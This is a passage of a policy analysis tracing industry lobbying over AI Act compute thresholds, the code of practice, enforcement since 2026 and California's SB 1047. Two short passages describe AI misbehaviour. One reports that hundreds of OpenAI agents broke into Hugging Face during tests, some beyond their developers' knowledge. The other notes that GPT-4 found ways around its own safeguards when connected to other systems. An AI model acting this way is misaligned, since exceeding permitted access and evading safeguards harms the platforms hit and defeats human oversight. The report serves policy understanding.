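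Google also conceded that capability is different from risk. A less capable model might be more dangerous if someone used it in a sensitive area, or if its developer released it in a way that let users remove the safety filters. Google had made much the same complaint about compute. Unlike a compute threshold, performance tests would have examined the model itself. But if a model was tested with its safeguards on, good filters might keep it out of the top tier despite its dangerous abilities, and users could later remove those filters if the model was open-weight.

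### Testing by outsiders

Google opposed mandatory external testing before and after an AI model's release, and called a universal duty to use outside red-teamers disproportionate. The comparison with cars does not support this position, because carmakers in the EU generally cannot sell a new mass-market car until it has passed crash tests overseen by an approval authority.

Google's reasons were mostly practical. The industry had no settled standards for how much access testers should get, which weaknesses they should look for, or how they should report them. There might not be enough qualified people, and a tester who worked for several companies could learn the secrets of each. Publishing the weaknesses might also help attackers. Google's non-paper suggested requiring developers to have an approach to red-teaming and to disclose their methods, but not their results.

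The shortage of testers was real, and Microsoft mentioned it too. But Google treated the lack of standards as a reason to delay external testing while proposing to define the top tier through tests that also lacked standards. It also wrote that "foundation models of any capability" posed no concrete risk, so developers should do their own assessments and regulators should check them, as EU law allows for many products. The claim that there was no concrete risk is hard to reconcile with Google's request for tests that would find new safety risks. A few days later, the European AI Forum and Aleph Alpha, which had far less money, accepted outside red-teaming for closed models.

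### The trade associations

The trade associations were generally more hostile to a top tier than Microsoft was. On 19 October CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wrote to the negotiators about "asymmetric" obligations, its term for duties that apply only to some providers. *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023) rejected both compute and user numbers as "arbitrary size criteria". The association wanted the Act to regulate AI systems by their use, as the Commission had proposed, and to make companies give their customers the information needed to comply.

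CCIA Europe argued that a threshold would create a "glass ceiling" and penalise success, because a European company approaching it would have to decide whether further growth was worth the extra duties. The association also said that no evidence linked risk to the size of the provider, that a small company can cause huge damage, and that large ones have built-in incentives to be careful. Spain's criterion measured the compute used to train a model, not the size of the company. Large companies were more likely to cross such a threshold because training is expensive, but a small company with enough funding could cross it too.

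CCIA Europe argued more convincingly that legislators had too little time. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, also reserves its heaviest duties for the largest services. Legislators spent 18 months debating where to draw that line, and some governments later found that services they considered risky had fallen outside it. CCIA Europe called trying to draw a similar line for AI in a few weeks "rolling the dice". The lack of time was also an argument against Google's benchmarks.

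On 23 November, five days after France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper, a larger group of associations supported governments' moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 industry representatives, including the heads of Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, wrote, without explaining why, that the concept of "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof". Google, by contrast, had believed that experts could learn to measure capability and had wanted them to start.

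Transparency was the least controversial duty they could have chosen. A week later, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre for foundation models, drafted a compromise for the negotiators. It found that transparency was the main common ground between the Parliament, Spain and the three governments. It also proposed a higher tier for models that had a significant impact on society.

A further joint letter followed on 27 November, published through DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) and BSA (2023), among others. Its signatories complained that the proposals for general-purpose AI and foundation models had "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". They also objected that the criteria "highly capable" and "high impact" had no clear link to risk. Better measurement would have answered DIGITALEUROPE's objection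 but not this one, because a regulator might measure capability perfectly and still not know which models were dangerous.

The table sets out what each of them asked for. Meta's amendments date from September, before Spain's plan for tiers became public.

| Actor | Any model rules? | A top tier? | Compute as the criterion? | External testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Preferably a code of practice, with binding rules only for high-risk uses | Preferably not; if required, based on performance | Rejected | Opposed as a general duty |
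| Microsoft | Yes, a reduced Article 28b | Yes, from October, with duties only for the most capable models | No known position | Opposed as a general duty; promised for its own highly capable models |
| Meta | Preferably none; otherwise exempt open models or give them separate rules | No known position | No known position | No known position |
| CCIA Europe | No, beyond sharing information with customers | Opposed | Rejected | Not mentioned |
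| DIGITALEUROPE and national associations | Transparency only | Opposed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DOT Europe, BSA and other associations | Critical of the proposals | Critical of the criteria | No known position | No known position |

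## The case for a top tier, and how the figure moved from 10^26 to 10^25

By November 2023 the Parliament's negotiators, the Spanish presidency and the Commission all supported a tiered approach, with light duties for every general-purpose AI model and heavier ones for the most capable. They agreed on the tiers well before they settled the training-compute threshold. The draft threshold was still 10^26 FLOP on 28 November, but by 6 December it was 10^25.

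### Why the developer should have duties

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected companies that build high-risk AI systems to get the information they needed from their suppliers, who "should cooperate, as appropriate". Cornelia Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for one task such as classifying images. A customer can test a narrow model on its task, but can't test a general-purpose model on everything it can do.

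The member states tried to close this gap in December 2022 by extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. But a provider could have avoided them, as Kutterer points out, by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use, without changing the model.

Some dangers are also not tied to any particular use. The presidency made this argument in a note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It was concerned about models whose abilities nobody fully understood yet, and cited a threat to public health at large and massive disinformation that harms democracy as examples of systemic risk. A law that lists dangerous uses cannot cover an undiscovered ability. Testing before release might reveal it, but only the developer can run those tests or allow others to.

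In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, for example, the model could find dangerous alternatives to what its own safeguards blocked when testers connected it to other systems. But Kutterer adds that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. This supports placing duties on model developers in general more than it supports a separate tier for the largest models.

The separate tier was mainly meant to keep the burden proportionate. Thorough testing is expensive, and the Parliament's original text would have imposed much the same duties on a start-up as on OpenAI. Kutterer argues that with a top tier, the strict rules apply to only a few developers but benefit every company that builds on their models. Daniel Privitera, who heads the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), wanted to limit strict rules to the strongest models for similar reasons. He also told Table.Media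 that Europe would harm itself by letting American developers write their own rules.

A group of researchers, think tanks and civil-society organisations defended the Spanish approach in an open letter. They argued that duties on developers would protect smaller European companies as well as citizens, and asked governments to resist lobbying by large technology companies. This contradicted Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's claim that model rules would hurt young European firms. Both sides were partly right, because Europe had a few start-ups that trained large models and many more that bought access to them. A top tier suited the companies buying access well and, in 2023, placed little burden on the start-ups training models.

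The presidency proposed training compute as a stopgap until there were tools to predict or measure the capabilities of the most advanced models. It acknowledged that the research behind this proxy was very recent and covered only language models. Google had raised similar doubts and concluded that the law should leave the measure to voluntary codes. The presidency preferred an imperfect threshold that would work from the start, with a procedure for correcting it.

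### From one set of duties to two tiers

Article 28b, which the Parliament adopted in June 2023, had no tiers. Developers would have had to reduce risks, document the model and register it in an EU database for every foundation model, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

The presidency's plan of 17 October still required all developers to document and evaluate their models, give information to the companies building on them, and let those companies test them. Providers of "very capable" models would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, and regular red-teaming by outside testers vetted by a new AI Office. Independent auditors would check that they complied. As a last resort, the AI Office could suspend a model.

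The presidency described "very capable" models as ones that went beyond the current state of the art. It wanted to set the compute threshold at the level it expected of the best models released in 2024 or 2025, but gave no number. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the AI Office and could try to rebut the presumption that the model was "very capable". In exceptional cases, the Office could also add a model that fell below the threshold. The final Act kept nearly all of this procedure.

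The plan also had separate duties for general-purpose systems with many users. For these, the presidency did suggest numbers, 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, which it put in square brackets to show that they were provisional.

By early November the Parliament's negotiators had given up uniform rules for all foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The firm noted that the stricter duties would mainly affect leading providers, most of them outside Europe. On 5 November the presidency circulated a draft that required all developers to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Two days later it proposed giving the Commission sole power to enforce some of the duties. The Commission could demand access to a model during an investigation and would have to use adversarial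 evaluations for "high-impact" models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, replied on 8 November with four preliminary criteria for recognising high-impact models, all with firm thresholds, according to *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They were due to discuss the criteria with colleagues the next day. On 10 November the talks broke down over French, German and Italian opposition, and on 18 November the three governments circulated their non-paper proposing codes of conduct instead.

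The following day, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but made codes of practice the main tool for models with systemic risks, as *EU AI Legislation* summarises. The Parliament's negotiators were open to a code as long as the law also contained some basic duties, such as giving technical information to companies that build on a model, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Commission's middle position was that a company could use a code to show that it complied with the law, but the code would not replace it.

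### The drafts of 28 November and 6 December

On 28 November the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a full set of draft articles and asked whether they could accept them. This second note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has the same title as the October one. The presidency assured governments that the draft contained "only very limited obligations". The presidency had already dropped the duty Google opposed, which was to bring in vetted outside red-teamers.

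The ambassadors were due to discuss the draft on 1 December. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The next version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, differed in several important ways:

| | 28 November | 6 December |
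|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| 10,000 registered business users | A second presumption of systemic risk | One factor in the Commission's decision to designate a model |
| Model evaluation | Every provider | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing | Described in the documentation "where applicable" | Required in the upper tier |
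| Energy use | A possible topic for codes of practice | Upper tier must track and report it |
| Marking AI-generated content | Every provider of a model that generates it | Moved to the Act's separate transparency rules |
| Notifying the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the criteria | Also within two weeks of learning that the model will meet them |
| Changing the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |

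Lowering the threshold made a large practical difference. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released eight months later, exceeded the December threshold but would have been well below the November one.

Removing the presumption based on users had the opposite effect. A company could attract 10,000 business customers with a small, cheap model, and a successful European start-up might have done so long before it could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. Under the December draft, the Commission could still consider the number of users, but a provider would enter the upper tier on that basis only if the Commission decided to designate its model.

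Smaller developers also gained from the change to model evaluation. In November, every provider would have had to evaluate its models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. In December, a provider below the threshold only had to document the model, inform the companies building on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The draft exempted open-source models from some of these duties. Providers above the threshold had to evaluate their models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in them, and assess the risks from their development, release and use.

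The changes would therefore put more models in the upper tier and give them more duties, while models in the lower tier would have fewer. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought this left the lower tier "extremely toothless". He argued that even models trained with 10^24 FLOP posed safety and cybersecurity risks too serious to leave to self-regulation.

Hacker's criticism is fair about the duties, but a threshold of 10^24 would soon have covered small models. By 2025 it would have included Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. Requiring some basic security testing of every model would address his concern more easily than extending the top tier to small ones. The November draft had come closer to this by requiring every model to be evaluated.

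### Who lowered the threshold

The public record does not show who asked for the lower figure or why, and the drafts do not explain it. According to its heading, the December version marks changes from "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had prepared at least one earlier version, in which the number may have changed. On 10 December, the German AI Association's *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that negotiators had "tightened" the compute threshold in the last trilogue, but did not identify who had proposed this.

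The Spanish presidency probably borrowed the 10^26 figure from President Biden's executive order, a research paper, or both. Spain gave no compute figure in mid-October, and Biden signed the order, which set a 10^26 threshold, on 30 October. Kutterer notes that a prominent paper from July 2023 had also used 10^26 as an example of a simple rule for recognising potentially dangerous models.

Kutterer, citing the think tank The Future Society, reports that the negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The lowest would have put almost any language model in the upper tier, since training even a small model with 7 billion parameters can use hundreds of times as much compute. The final threshold of 10^25 was still near the top of that range.

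One possible reason for the change is the draft's definition of high-impact capabilities. On 28 November the presidency defined them as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. But no developer was known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the best models would have met the definition without triggering the presumption, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one. At 10^25, the presumption covered GPT-4. This would have been a good reason to lower the number, but there is no evidence that the negotiators considered it.

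The lower figure may also have been a concession to the Parliament. The same draft gave the Parliament other things it wanted, including energy reporting and delegated acts. In November the presidency had told governments that it meant to insist on implementing acts but might have to give way on some. Implementing acts give member states more influence over the Commission's decisions, whereas the Parliament can veto a delegated act, so the use of delegated acts gave it a say over future thresholds.

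Judging by the pattern of changes, the most plausible explanation is a trade between the institutions. The Parliament got a lower threshold and stricter duties for the largest developers, and the governments that worried about European start-ups got fewer duties for everyone else and no automatic test based on users. A trade would also explain why Mistral and Aleph Alpha could accept the result even though the threshold had become stricter.

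The December draft shows that the drafters were working fast. In the article on classification, they had replaced point (b), the criterion of market reach, with the Commission's power to designate a model. But the new point (b) still referred to capabilities or impact "equivalent to those of points a) and b)", and so partly to itself. Most likely, someone removed the user presumption late and nobody had time to correct the references.

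### The deal of December 2023

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in the first session, which lasted 22 hours, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. After a break, they spent Friday 8 December on banned practices and national security, and reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" on models, while the Council had the upper hand on security. The Council won exceptions that allow police to use live facial recognition in certain cases, such as to prevent terrorist attacks. The Parliament may have accepted these partly because it had already got its way on models. The deal dealt with 21 open issues in about 36 hours, and the details of what the sides had traded were still unclear when Social Europe's *The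 AI Act* discussed it.

France, Germany and Italy did not get the self-regulation they had asked for, but codes of practice remained important in the Act. Under the December draft, providers could use a code of practice to show that they met their legal duties until an official European standard was ready. Providers who did not follow an approved code would have to convince the Commission that they complied in some other way. If a code was late or inadequate, the Commission could write the detailed rules itself. The three governments had wanted no penalties at first, but Agence Europe reported that breaking the Act's obligations could bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

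The German AI Association thought the agreement largely followed Spain's recent proposals and was in some respects lighter than the Parliament's original position. It welcomed the deal overall but still objected to the compute threshold, because developers were moving towards smaller models that needed less hardware. It preferred criteria such as the number of business users, though it found many of the additional criteria too vague for companies to plan around.

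The association's preference is odd for a group that represents start-ups. A count of business users is harder to evade than a compute threshold, but it penalises the commercial success its members hope for.

### French and German resistance until February 2024

The dispute continued after the December deal, partly because there was no finished text. The negotiators had agreed only on principles for the last open topics, which was unusual in EU lawmaking, and officials had to turn these into legal wording over the following weeks, as Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* explains. Governments that disliked the deal therefore had another chance to change it or vote against it.

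President Emmanuel Macron criticised the agreement within days, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France and Germany both withheld their support into the new year. According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the outcome remained uncertain until 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

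Whatever assurances France and Germany received in those eight weeks, the Act kept the 10^25 threshold and both tiers. The changes that helped European developers most, the lighter lower tier and the codes of practice, were already in the draft of 6 December.

### The final Article 51

The adopted Article 51 kept both routes into the systemic-risk tier. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

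In March 2025, lawmakers who had shaped the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, quoting the recital under which a model can present systemic risk because of its capabilities or its reach (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). A small model with very many users could therefore still be in the upper tier, but only if the Commission chose to put it there.

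The Act's wording remains partly circular. Kutterer notes that the negotiators defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. Neither definition specifies which abilities are dangerous, so the compute threshold is the only part of the test that a company can apply without the Commission's help. This makes the threshold more important in practice than its legal status suggests.

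The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises as developers build better models, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. Over time, more and more models will trigger the presumption even though they are far behind the best ones.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the number and add benchmarks or other indicators. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and an objection from either one blocks the change.

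The December draft only empowered the Commission to make such changes. The final wording is closer to an obligation, but it leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

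## Company pressure on the European threshold since adoption

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with the 10^25 threshold, but it did not specify how to count training compute or how providers should carry out their duties. The Commission had a year to settle these questions before the duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. In the meantime, companies could try to influence the details, ask for more time, or urge the Commission to use its power to change the threshold.

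### The guidelines of July 2025

The Act set no compute threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, suggested one in a working paper and opened a survey for industry and other interested parties. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, a model able to generate text or images would have been presumed general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP.

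The AI Office admitted in the same paper that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and said it was looking for other measures that were fairly easy to apply. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the admission an understatement. He doubted that the amount of computation indicated a model's risk, and asked how the Commission would audit that amount. Cloud companies' records could help with the audit.

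In the final guidelines of 18 July, the Commission raised the figure to 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the Commission also now calls the figure an "indicative criterion" instead of a presumption. The 10^25 presumption remained because it is in the Act itself, which guidelines cannot change.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10^22 FLOP training run costs about $7,000 and a 10^23 FLOP run about $70,000. Almost any start-up that trains its own models could afford either, so raising the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 mainly helped developers of very small models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Commission's own example models had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. All of them would have exceeded the draft threshold, but the smallest runs fell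 below the final one.

The rule for companies that modify someone else's model seems to have changed more. Pinsent Masons reports that under the draft, a company would have become a provider if its modification used more than a third of the relevant threshold. For general-purpose models, that meant more than 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of 10^22. Under the final rule, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Orrick describes the draft and final rules in the same way, but Pinsent Masons gives the draft's figures.

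If Pinsent Masons is right, the draft would have covered a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. The hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model took 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and fine-tuning it with the usual 1% of that compute would have put a company just over the draft limit. To exceed the limit in the final rule, the same company would need to use more than thirty times as much compute for fine-tuning.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold for a new model. Few companies would use that much compute to adapt a model. Even a company that does is responsible only for its own modification, so it has to add to the original provider's documentation rather than write its own.

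The Commission was stricter with the original developer. Its guidelines treat a model as the same model however much its provider continues to train it, before or after release. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later used another 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune it would therefore cross the 10^25 threshold.

When a provider contests a model's place in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. An objection therefore has a better chance if the model is just above 10^25 than if it is far above it. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model belongs to the tier from the moment it met the conditions, so the provider gains no time by objecting.

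The guidelines also explain which open-source models qualify for exemptions. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Orrick's comparison does not link the changes to any particular company's request. The higher entry threshold and the looser rule on modification helped small developers and companies that adapt other people's models, which suggests that the Commission listened to complaints about the burden on them. The changes did little for the largest developers, whose models were far above both the old and new entry thresholds.

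### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice sets out how a provider can comply with the rules, while the guidelines explain which models the rules cover. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for providers of models in the systemic-risk tier.

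The first 26 signatories of the European Commission's AI code included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had led the opposition to model rules in 2023, but by signing they agreed to follow a detailed version of those rules. Google signed but warned that Europe's AI rules could hold back innovation.

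Meta refused to sign the code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". The Act still applies to Meta.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Its partial signature does not seem to be a protest against the systemic-risk tier, because the chapter it signed is the one that depends on the compute threshold.

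In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Cohere, and mentioned xAI separately. Meta was still not on the list, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

If a company signs the code, the Commission focuses on whether the company follows it and may take this into account when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign have to explain how they comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information. Orrick notes that the Commission did not specify the legal basis for expecting these companies to report their measures without a request.

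Signing the code gives a company limited legal certainty, which Reuters described as the advantage of signing. In a recital to the 2026 amendments, the legislators wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could in principle follow the code and still breach the law.

### The two-year delay and the omnibus law

On 3 July 2025, shortly before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, published a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years, for both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other EU laws. The Commission refused the next day. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* confirms that the duties for models began on schedule in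 August.

Existing models already had roughly the delay the executives wanted. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and need not retrain them if retraining is not feasible. A pause would therefore have mattered most to companies about to release new models. Mistral was one of these companies, but it signed the code within a month of asking for the delay.

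The companies had more success with high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act to make it easier to apply. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

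They did not extend this reasoning to models. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose AI models. The omnibus rewrites only one paragraph in the Act's chapter on these models, Article 56(6). The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice by implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Providers can still rely on a code that is found adequate. The omnibus does not change the threshold, the procedure for contesting it or the duties of either tier.

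The omnibus affects large model developers through their products. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. If OpenAI builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, for example, the AI Office can inspect OpenAI's EU premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make it cooperate. These new powers cover the chatbot but not the underlying model, which the Act regulates separately.

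The omnibus lowered the maximum fines for mid-sized companies, but again only under the rules on AI systems. A European start-up that had outgrown the legal definition of a small company therefore faced the same maximum fines as before for breaking the rules on models.

### Proposals to change the threshold

Mistral AI returned to the subject in a 2026 policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, which is mostly about visas, investment and public procurement. Among its proposals for simplifying EU digital law, the company asks legislators to clarify the documentation requirements and "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models. The Act has already defined one since 2024, and the recommendation does not include a number. Mistral may want a different figure, clearer criteria for models that the Commission designates below 10^25, or both.

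Two of Mistral's other proposals would probably make more difference. One would apply new rules only once the standards and guidelines explaining them are available. If legislators had followed this principle in 2025, the duties for models could have started much later, because the final guidelines appeared only two weeks before the deadline.

It also wants model developers to have access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test their technology under an authority's supervision. The omnibus partly provides for this by allowing the AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. The sandbox could cover only AI systems under the Office's supervision, not models themselves.

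The experts and governments that urged the Commission in April 2026 to update the threshold were more direct than Mistral. By then the Commission had been considering alternatives to compute for at least a year. It had also drawn on a pool of experts at the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, for the guidelines. But the guidelines relied on compute even more than the Act did, because they added the lower figure of 10^23 and the one-third rule.

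The threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026. The legislators could have changed Article 51 directly when they amended the Act through the omnibus, but they chose to leave the matter to the Commission. The omnibus restates the Commission's power to amend the threshold by delegated act. That power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also withdraw it at any time.

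A company that wants a threshold higher than 10^25 has to convince the Commission and avoid a veto, while one content with the current threshold doesn't have to do anything.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on models in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to correct problems and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

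It was also hiring 38 additional staff, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7, which also mentioned a new channel for whistleblowers. The omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget negotiations.

The AI Office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

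The other set covered security, independent outside testing, and monitoring after release. The AI Office did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Providers must answer such requests and can be fined for wrong or incomplete answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments for such evaluations.

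Virkkunen later described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Google and Microsoft had opposed this requirement in 2023, and the Spanish presidency had removed it from the draft. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. If the Commission enforces Virkkunen's reading, the companies will lose some of what they won in the negotiations.

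On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents. During tests that summer, around 700 OpenAI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had reported similar incidents. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

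She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies did not know what their agents were doing. A compute threshold identifies which developers the Commission should question, but the Commission still depends on those developers for most of the information.

The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests when Virkkunen spoke. She said that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that formal investigations could follow.

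## The case for SB 1047 and its 10^26 threshold

SB 1047 was narrower than the AI Act. It had no lighter tier for ordinary general-purpose models, and its safety duties concerned only "critical harms". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also listed harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all category covered other harms of comparable severity.

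The legislature published twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The 10^26 figure stayed the same throughout, but the conditions around it changed considerably.

### From similar performance to training cost

As introduced in February, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks, and models below the relevant threshold that had similar general capability. The similar-performance clause remained in the amended version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed.

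This clause partly answered an objection Google had raised in Brussels, that a compute threshold misses small but dangerous models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so within a few years a small company might have matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations at a fraction of the cost, and the bill would have applied to it.

In February, the bill did not yet include cost as a legal condition, although Akin Gump told clients in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that a 10^26 system would cost over $100 million to train. By June, the bill included a cost condition and no longer contained the similar-performance clause. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a covered model as one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs.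 Developers were to estimate the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company could not avoid coverage by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

As computing got cheaper, the $100 million cost test would have raised the amount of compute a model needed before the bill applied. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26. If the price halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26. Supporters could therefore promise start-ups that falling prices would not bring them under the bill. But once training a model as capable as the covered ones cost less than $100 million, a company could do so without any of the bill's duties.

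The June amendments also removed the "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. Without the exemption and the similar-performance clause, the bill covered new models based only on compute and cost.

### Fine-tuned models

Under the June version of the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became responsible for it. The August amendments added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the added condition would have made no difference until the price of computing fell by more than half.

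Below these thresholds, the original developer remained responsible for the fine-tuned copy. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others might retrain with nearly a third of the original compute. OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

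The August amendments seem to have introduced a drafting error. They put the $10 million condition into the definitions of both a new covered model and the fine-tuned copies for which the original developer was responsible. Read literally, the text left a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars outside both definitions. A court might have read the text more sensibly, but the committee had been worried about exactly this kind of cheap fine-tuning.

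### Who could change the thresholds

The Assembly committee was not sure that 10^26 operations was the right threshold. It noted that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that compute. It thought GPT-4 probably could not cause a critical harm, but that better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous. It also thought 10^26 models might prove harmless, and that testing them rigorously would make little sense once developers were training models a hundred or a thousand times larger.

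The committee solved this by letting a regulator update both compute thresholds from 2027. The final bill gave the job to the Government Operations Agency, a state department, and required it to issue new regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider which models had proved dangerous, what thresholds federal law used, and what companies, academics and open-source developers thought. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would continue to apply.

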